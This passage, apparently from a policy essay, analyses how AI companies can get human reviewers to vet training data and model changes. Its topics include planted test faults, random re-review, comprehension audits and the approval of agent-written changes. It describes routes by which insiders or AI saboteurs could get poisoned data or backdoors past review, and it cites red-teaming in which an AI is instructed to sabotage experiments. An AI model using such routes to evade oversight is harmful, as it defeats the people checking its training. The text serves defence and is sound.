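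But rotation can also have the opposite effect. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that the chance of a successor finding what a loan officer hid keeps the officer honest only if the bank can verify the information. If the information rests on personal impressions, the bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both can slack off. They find in data on individual loans that rotation can hurt performance.

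The same question of blame arises when one person approves a dataset for an experiment and another approves it for release. If the first approver lists the rows she read, the tests she ran and the questions she asked, the second can verify that list, which isn't possible with a comment like "looked fine to me". Rotating reviewers without such records would probably do more harm than good, since the company would lose the first approver's knowledge and gain little.

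### What the reviewer sees first

An approver who reads the author's description first tends to confirm it, as primed nurses did with doses. The system can prevent this by controlling the order in which she sees things:

1. The author writes down the purpose of the change and its expected effect, for example that tax answers will improve on a named test and nothing else will move.
2. The system stores this statement and gives the approver the data, the settings and a sample of rows that it has picked.
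3. The approver writes a sentence or two on what the change would teach a model.
4. The system shows her the author's statement, and she asks about any difference.

Independent checks take nurses a few extra minutes. Checking a dataset this way would take longer, because the approver has to work out its purpose for herself. The extra work is hard to justify for a routine change of settings, but not for new data that will go into a released model.

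The author's prediction is also useful later. If training on a tax dataset changes how the model discusses elections, someone can compare the result with the prediction and ask why they differ. This works better for mistakes than for sabotage, because a saboteur will predict only the effects he wants people to see.

Small requests make the approver's third step practical, since she can describe 200 similar conversations far more easily than a file that mixes four topics. If approvers spend about the same effort on every request, as open-source reviewers seemed to, small requests should also get more attention per row. However, they create more paperwork for the author and give an insider more chances to spread a bad change over many requests. The insider risk is another reason to show the approver the combined difference.

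### Limits on reviews, and time to do them

In the running example, 25 reviewers share 300 changes a day and have ten minutes for each if they split the work equally, which reviewers rarely do. Rigby and colleagues cite Hajari and colleagues' study of open-source projects, in which the busiest 20% of reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. With the same split, five of the 25 would review 240 changes a day, or 48 each, with two and a half minutes per change. The other 20 would have 40 minutes per change.

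A daily cap would limit how much the busiest five reviewers take on. Nobody seems to have published a trial of one, so the evidence is indirect, such as the finding that trainee radiologists' reports had more major discrepancies at the end of long shifts. Capping minutes makes more sense than capping requests, because a limit of eight requests a day, whatever their size, gives authors a reason to make each request bigger.

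Caps on daily approvals create queues, which managers can at least see. If each of the 25 reviewers may approve only eight changes a day, 100 of each day's 300 changes are left over. A cap is therefore no use unless the company also sends fewer changes to people or finds more reviewers.

How the system handles requests over the cap matters more for security than the cap itself. If it automatically approves requests that have waited too long, an insider can get one through by flooding the queue. Requests over the cap should stay blocked. Each author should also have a limit, or one engineer with a dozen agents could use up everyone's reviewing time.

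It isn't clear that spreading the work more evenly makes reviews faster. Microsoft reported that reviews finished 14–21% sooner when its software took reviewers' workload into account, but Meta found no significant change. Ericsson tried something similar and dropped it. None of the three measured whether rested reviewers find more problems.

Reviewers also need time that their managers count as work. Two hours a day for 25 people comes to 50 hours, or a little over six full-time jobs. An engineer who has to spend two hours a day on reviews but keeps the same targets will do the reviews in the evening or in a hurry. Her manager could lower her other targets by a quarter.

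Whether this is worth the money depends on how much harm a bad change does. Suppose again that one change in 10,000 is bad and costs $50 million. With 300 changes a day, the expected harm is $1.5 million a day if nobody catches the bad ones. At $200 an hour, 50 more hours of review would cost $10,000 a day, so the extra time would pay for itself if it helped reviewers catch one more bad change in 100. All these figures are invented, and the harm is the least certain, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

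### Whether it slows research

Researchers will point out that some of these measures would slow them down. Naming a reviewer made reviews at Meta faster, but caps, early closing dates and checks made without the author's description all take time.

GitHub, the main website where programmers share and review code, has met the same complaint. Its AI assistant, Copilot, can write code changes, and GitHub required a person to approve certain automatic jobs, such as tests, before they ran on those changes. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that waiting for approval slows testing and lets project administrators turn the requirement off "despite the risks". It remains on by default.

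With the risk tiers described earlier, review delays only the few experiments that succeed, so an AI company doesn't have to choose between speed and safety for a whole project. A researcher who has spent three weeks on a dataset can usually wait two days for a proper review. I think the objection to delay is much weaker at that point than at launch, though two days will matter a lot to a company racing a competitor to a release.

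### Accountability and the right to refuse

Experiments on people who work with automated aids give only mixed support for telling approvers that they are personally responsible, though this is easy to do.

In flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people relied less blindly on the automation when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if they were held accountable. But the aid was wrong at least one time in five, so checking it often turned up an error, whereas an approver of training changes may check for three years before finding one.

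Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in modern computerised cockpits, and holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

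In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest read only general information. Those who read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than the others, and participants who checked more tended to choose better. Those who read about their responsibility checked no more than those who read only general information, perhaps because they already knew they were responsible and learned nothing they could act on.

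Telling approvers how their tools fail, with recent examples of faults that the AI reviewer missed, seems better than reminding them of their duty. A company can also hold approvers accountable for their work, such as which rows they read and which questions they asked. Judging them by results hardly works when a bad change comes along only every few years.

An approver needs to be able to refuse in two different ways. She may hand a request back because she isn't qualified or has no time, as Meta's reviewers can. She may also refuse the change itself, and that is harder if the author is senior to her, as junior nurses found. I don't know of any trial of a right to refuse, but some rules for it follow from the problem:

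- A refusal needs only a short reason, and an unanswered question is reason enough.
- The author may appeal, but only to someone outside both people's line of management, who sees the refusal first.
- The approver's manager does not count refusals or delays against her.

The last rule is the hardest to enforce, because a manager can mark someone down for being "difficult" without mentioning reviews. A few people will also use the right to avoid work or to block a rival's project. The appeal deals with blocked projects, and the company can look for work avoidance by comparing how often each person hands requests back.

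### Emergencies

NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when an immediate response is necessary to protect public or environmental safety. Most companies therefore keep a way around the rule, and an insider who can choose when to act will wait until the rule can be bypassed.

AI companies need such a route less for training than for most other work. The urgent step is usually to withdraw a bad model and restore the previous one, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The previous model has already been approved, so it is safe to let one person on duty restore it. Training a new model on new data takes at least hours, so a second approver has time to look at the data.

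If a company still wants an emergency route for new training changes, it should make the route unattractive to anyone without an emergency. One person from outside the author's team, named in advance on a rota, gives provisional approval. Someone who had no part in that decision then does the full review within, say, two working days. Until the review is complete, nobody may start another run from the new weights, and if the deadline passes first, the system automatically reverts to the earlier checkpoint. The deadline matters because people forget temporary exceptions, as Citigroup did with its loosened trading control.

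The later review has to be compulsory and complete. This is difficult because the change is already live by then and the reviewer's colleagues would like to keep it. A company should also count how often people use the emergency route. If 5% of changes go through it, most of them probably aren't emergencies.

### Who approves an agent's work

When an AI agent prepares a change, the person who directed the agent is the author, because she chose the task, wrote the instructions, and could send the work back until it contained what she wanted. If the agent counted as the author, she could act as the second approver under the four-eyes rule, even though no other person had seen the change.

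GitHub applies this rule to code. According to its *Review output from Copilot*, when a developer asks Copilot for a change, their own approval doesn't count towards the number that the project requires, and another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, explains in *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* that the review should be independent of the developer who asked for the change. The rule is badly needed, because Agarwal and colleagues often found that only the person who assigned the work had examined it.

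More than one person can be an author in this sense. If an engineer takes over a colleague's agent halfway through, both have shaped the result and neither should approve it. If an agent runs every night from standing instructions, the author is whoever wrote or last edited those instructions. The system has to record who instructed each agent, because reviewers can't otherwise tell whose work a request from a bot's account is.

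Since September 2026, administrators have been able to use Copilot as a second approver by letting its approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Copilot's approval, like a person's, lapses when somebody adds new code. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. If an organisation let Copilot's approval count for changes that Copilot wrote, an engineer could get code accepted without a second person seeing it.

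For low-risk code that may be a reasonable trade-off, and Meta has made a similar one with RADAR. For data, rewards or weights that will enter a released model, the second approver should be a person who neither directed the agent nor wrote its instructions. She can use an AI reviewer to read what she can't, but she should make the decision. Changing the setting that lets an AI approve should also require a second person, because otherwise an insider with administrator's rights could switch it on temporarily.

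## Testing whether reviewers are looking

An AI company could adopt every rule described so far and still not know whether its approvers read what they approve, because it can tell little from approval rates. It can find out by slipping changes it knows are bad into the ones they review. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way.

### False weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and hardly ever find one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three reasons for this: screeners see threats more often, they get regular feedback, and the airport can measure how many threats each screener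 finds.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method worked at one European airport. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners pressed a button when they suspected something, and the system immediately showed whether it was a false threat. If it was, they examined the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further. Screeners knew that the system recorded their results. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

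### Whether planted targets improve detection

Laboratory experiments suggest that planting targets helps people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers mixed ordinary searches with "probe" trials, which contained a known target and gave people feedback. People then missed fewer rare targets. The researchers think this happened because people came to believe targets were more common, not because of the feedback itself.

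*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) reports that people detected more rare targets when false feedback changed how many they thought they had missed. The researchers suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms, so someone who thinks she has missed a lot becomes more willing to report a target.

Probes mainly drew people's attention to things that resembled the probes, so approvers who keep finding planted duplicates may get no better at spotting a poisoned file. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image. That is a demanding comparison because a second reader takes far more work than planting a few images, but the result is a reason to keep the second approver. Planted targets may also cause more false alarms, as the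 bursts of common targets described earlier did.

The threshold formula predicts that planting faults will lead to fewer misses and more false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example, who treats a miss as only 100 times as bad as a needless objection, misses about 90% of bad changes. If the company plants one fault in every 100 requests and she can't tell planted faults from real ones, her best threshold falls from 3.3 to about 1, and she misses 16%. But she also objects to 16% of sound changes, or about two a day, up from about one every 170 working days. Real people won't follow the formula exactly, but a company that plants faults should expect more questions from its approvers and give authors time to answer them.

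### Planting faults in the review queue

No AI developer is known to have published a procedure for planting faults among training changes. One could work like this:

1. A small team that neither proposes nor approves training changes prepares the faults. It can start with mistakes the company has made before, such as a reversed score, and add things an insider might try, such as a few hundred rows that don't match the description.
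2. Before submitting a fault, the team enters a digital fingerprint of its files in a dated register that approvers can't see.
3. The request joins the ordinary queue under the name of an author who has agreed to lend it, and the system assigns an approver in the usual way.
4. The system that launches training jobs refuses any job whose files match the register, whatever approvals it has.
5. After the approver has recorded her decision and reasons, the system tells her that the request was a test and shows her the fault.

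Some approvers will fail the test, so the block in step 4 has to work when they do. Fingerprints alone are not enough because reformatting a file changes its fingerprint, so the planted files should also sit in storage that no training job can read. The company could also choose faults that would do little harm if one got through.

If an approver caught an insider's bad dataset, the insider might claim it was a test, but a register with dates would disprove this. A member of the planting team could prepare a harmful dataset and then delete its entry, so deleting an entry should require two people.

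Approvers should get feedback on planted faults but not after every sound change, which would only remind them how rare faults are. Buser and colleagues describe a related problem at airports, where a screener who learns that the system did not plant a threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. So when an approver objects to a real change, the system should tell her that the change is real and that her objection still needs an answer.

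### What 26 tests can show

In the running example, each approver handles 12 requests a day, or 2,640 over 220 working days. At one planted fault per 100 requests, she would receive about 26 a year. If she catches 20 of them, her measured catch rate is 77%, but with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). The estimate for all 25 approvers together is much more precise. If they catch 500 of 650 planted faults, their average catch rate is probably between 74% and 80%.

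Buser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about airport scores, using about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Psychologists recommend at least 0.7 for rough comparisons and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 false threats per screener when the images were hard enough, and reaching 0.8 took 214 on average. An approver who gets 26 planted faults a year would need about four years to reach 0.7 and eight to reach 0.8. If approvers differ in skill as much as screeners do, one year's scores would have a reliability of about 0.4, so most of the differences between them would be due to chance. A company should therefore not discipline anyone based on one year's results.

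Pooled results can still show a lot, such as whether approvers catch fewer faults the day before a deadline, or miss faulty graders more often than faulty data.

Reviewing three planted faults a day takes up 1% of the approvers' time. Making more than 600 convincing faults a year is harder, although an AI system could produce variations on a few dozen. With risk tiers, there are only 15 full reviews a day, so planting a fault in one of every 100 gives 33 a year for the whole company. Planting one in every 20 gives 165, which is enough to measure how well the approvers do as a group, but each approver would still see only six or seven.

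### Objections to planted faults

Approvers may learn to recognise the tests. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 images with false threats from a real airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without such flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the false threats instead of 11.7%.

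Approvers could recognize planted datasets by signs such as an author who doesn't normally work on graders, or files that all come from the same generator. They also talk to each other, so the team should not send the same fault to one approver after another. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

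The airport evidence suggests that planted faults may also be easier to catch than real tampering. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners found 79% of the real items, and the average screener detected a larger share of the false threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that detection was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out images of simple, uncluttered bags. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, and an insider would choose a messy dataset. A company that measures a 77% catch rate should therefore assume that its rate for deliberate tampering is lower, perhaps much lower. The rate for data like Phantom Transfer's is probably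 close to zero, and planting such data repeatedly would only demoralise reviewers.

Tests can also damage trust. An approver who spends half an hour on a fake request loses time she needed for real ones, and authors may resent a company that deceives its own staff. Announcing the tests in advance helps, and so does keeping individual scores out of performance reviews.

Approvers might also stop taking real faults seriously. If the company plants a fault in 1 of every 100 changes, and 1 in 10,000 has a real fault, then about 99% of the bad changes in the queue are tests. An approver who finds altered rows will reasonably assume that she has passed a test, and may click "refuse" and move on. The procedure should require approvers to send the security team the same report whenever they suspect tampering, and the security team should not know at first which reports concern tests either.

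### Tests of the whole system

A planted fault goes through the ordinary queue, so it tests only the approver and any tools she uses. An insider can also look for a way around her, such as a low risk tier or the emergency route. To test those routes, someone has to play the insider and try whatever might work, as in the airports' covert tests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise such exercises, in which teams from its intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms would try to poison the companies' most advanced models.

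Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a version in which the saboteur is an AI system. The company instructs the AI to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results, then reports what percentage of these actions its oversight detects, overall and for each kind of task. They call this oversight red-teaming and rate its feasibility as low to moderate, because the company needs a sealed-off copy of its research environment that closely resembles the real one. They acknowledge that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure how much oversight people achieve in everyday work.

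Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal emphasises automated oversight over the understanding of the people involved. For training changes, the company can easily fix this by sending the AI saboteur's requests to human approvers who don't know about the exercise.

Chan and colleagues also suggest working backwards from known defects to find out how much human and automated review each one received. This method uses real defects, but it misses any that nobody has found.

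### Re-reviewing a random sample

Planted faults measure how often approvers catch known kinds of fault. To find real faults that approvers missed, a company can pick approved changes at random and have a second reviewer examine them in depth. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict until she has written her own, and whoever wrote a change should not know whether the company has picked it.

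If the system picks 5% of changes for deep review and the review catches 80% of bad ones, each bad change has a 4% chance of discovery (0.05 × 0.8). If an insider makes 20 bad changes, the company has a 56% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.96^20), which may well deter him, but if he needs only one, his risk is 4%.

The 80% is probably far too high for skilled sabotage. In an experiment on AI safety research, human auditors with the full research record fully identified the sabotage in only 17% of cases, according to Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. The table gives the chance of finding at least one bad change at both rates:

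| Share of changes re-reviewed | Share of bad ones the re-review catches | Insider makes 1 bad change | 3 bad changes | 20 bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 12% | 56% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.9% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 41% | 97% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 10% | 50% |

Sampling from all changes takes a lot of reviewer time. Five percent of 300 daily changes is 15, and re-reviewing them at 200 minutes each would use all the time the 25 approvers have for reviews. Sampling only the highest tier takes much less time, even at a higher rate. Re-reviewing 20% of that tier's 15 daily changes means three a day, or ten hours of work.

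Sampling also can't measure how often the worst faults occur. If one change in 10,000 is bad, a 5% sample with an 80% catch rate would find one about every 830 working days, even if the first approvers caught none. The company should therefore expect a year without any discoveries whether its approvers are good or useless. But a sample will quickly reveal common faults, such as duplicated data or descriptions that don't match the files, and a high rate of these is a sign that the first approvers aren't looking.

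### Finding a fault after training

A re-review is more useful the earlier it happens. If the reviewer finds altered rows before anyone trains on them, the company deletes the file and loses nothing. If she finds them after the run but before release, the company has to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training without them, because nobody can reliably remove one dataset's effect from finished weights. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws which reach a trained model are costly to fix for this reason, and that some may never be found.

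After release, the company also has to deal with everything the model has produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose developer discovers nine months after release that foreign agents had tampered with it. Every system updated with the model's help is now under suspicion, and companies and government agencies rewrite years of work because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. The same problem would arise for any model trained on text that a compromised model wrote.

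Even if a re-review finds a problem late, the company can still withdraw the model, check everything else the same author proposed, and look again at what the same approver let through. All of this requires a record of which datasets went into which weights. Sampled re-reviews should finish before release. If submissions close several days before the company fixes a model's contents, as suggested earlier, reviewers can use those days for this work.

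### Comprehension audits

A re-review examines the change itself. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed examining the people responsible for it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question them to find out whether they understand what they built. It has six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with expert knowledge learn how the company works and get access to its code and documents.
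2. **Monitoring.** They follow the company's work, including large training runs and upcoming releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. **Selection.** They choose pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs, within a fixed budget.
4. **The audit.** They study the work without telling the people responsible. Then they call a meeting at short notice, of perhaps 90 minutes, in which those people must answer without AI assistance. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
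5. **Response.** The people audited can correct the draft report and appeal to a review board. The company has to remedy any failure.
6. **Strategic updates.** The review board looks for trends and weaknesses in the audits themselves.

At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can.

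After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until auditors have verified the remedy. The restriction still applies during an appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

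One of the paper's two invented cases resembles a training change. A team has built a tool, about 70% of it written by AI agents, that tries out fine-tuning settings and automatically passes on the best checkpoint. A colleague has reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the tool leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so a broken run can win. Nobody on the team knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

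In the other case, an engineer can't justify leaving out an odd test result, but she passes because she understands what she did and admits the gap. The audit therefore measures whether people understand their work, not whether the work is correct. A malicious insider understands his own bad dataset, so he would probably pass. To guard against him, auditors would also have to question the second approver. They could ask her what the data would teach a model, which rows she read and what would have made her refuse to approve it.

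### How many audits it takes

If a share *f* of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits all miss the problem is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a probability *P* of finding at least one failure, the company therefore needs

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

audits, rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues print the results without the formula, which reproduces all of their numbers. The last row, for a 1% failure rate, comes from the same formula:

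| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If auditors recognise only half, a 90% chance of catching at least one failure takes 45 audits instead of 22 when the true failure rate is 10%. The method suits detecting a widespread loss of understanding, where 17 audits a quarter may be enough. If only one change in 10,000 is bad, a 90% chance of catching at least one would take about 23,000 audits.

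Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding. One aim is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot finds no gaps in understanding, it will be unclear whether the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect when they don't. Including a few pieces of work whose creators are known not to understand them would help settle this, much as planted faults do for approvals.

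Bodkin and colleagues also expect the possibility of an audit to make people more careful. They rely on research by Mosier and colleagues, whose results on accountability were mixed, as described earlier. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because there are few large AI companies and an auditor who fails one may lose that company as a customer or lose access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

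### Routine indicators

The cheapest evidence is what the review system already records. Each of the usual indicators can point to a problem, but a good value proves little, and each gets worse when managers start to reward it:

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show | What happens if it becomes a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a request | Someone who approved 6,000 conversations in five seconds did not read them | Whether someone who had the page open for 40 minutes was reading | Approvers leave pages open |
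| Share of silent approvals | A sudden rise, as at He and colleagues' company, is a reason to investigate | Whether a silent approver read the data | Approvers type "looks good" or have an AI write their comments |
| Refusal rate | A change in one person's habits | Whether the refusals, or the approvals, were right | Approvers object to trifles |
| Spread between reviewers | Some people are stricter than others | Which of them is right | Everyone moves towards the average |

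The spread in refusal rates is the most informative of the four if the system assigns requests at random, because every approver then gets a similar mix. If approvers refuse 3% of requests on average and each reviews 2,640, chance alone would put most approvers' rates between about 2.3% and 3.7%. An approver who refuses 0.5% either has a different standard from her colleagues or isn't reading the requests. If authors choose their own approvers, the same gap may only mean that she gets the easy requests.

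Bodkin and colleagues suggest further indicators from records of people's conversations with AI agents, such as how precisely people specify a task, how much they question the result and how long they spend inspecting it. These would help most with authors who delegate the work. Nobody has tested them, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable numbers don't prove understanding.

A company can check its indicators against planted faults. Review time is a useful warning sign at that company if approvers who spend less than two minutes on a request catch a smaller share of planted faults than the others do, such as 30% against 80%. With 650 planted faults a year, split evenly between the two groups, the company could detect a difference of about ten percentage points. It has to repeat the comparison, because approvers who learn of the two-minute limit will start taking longer.
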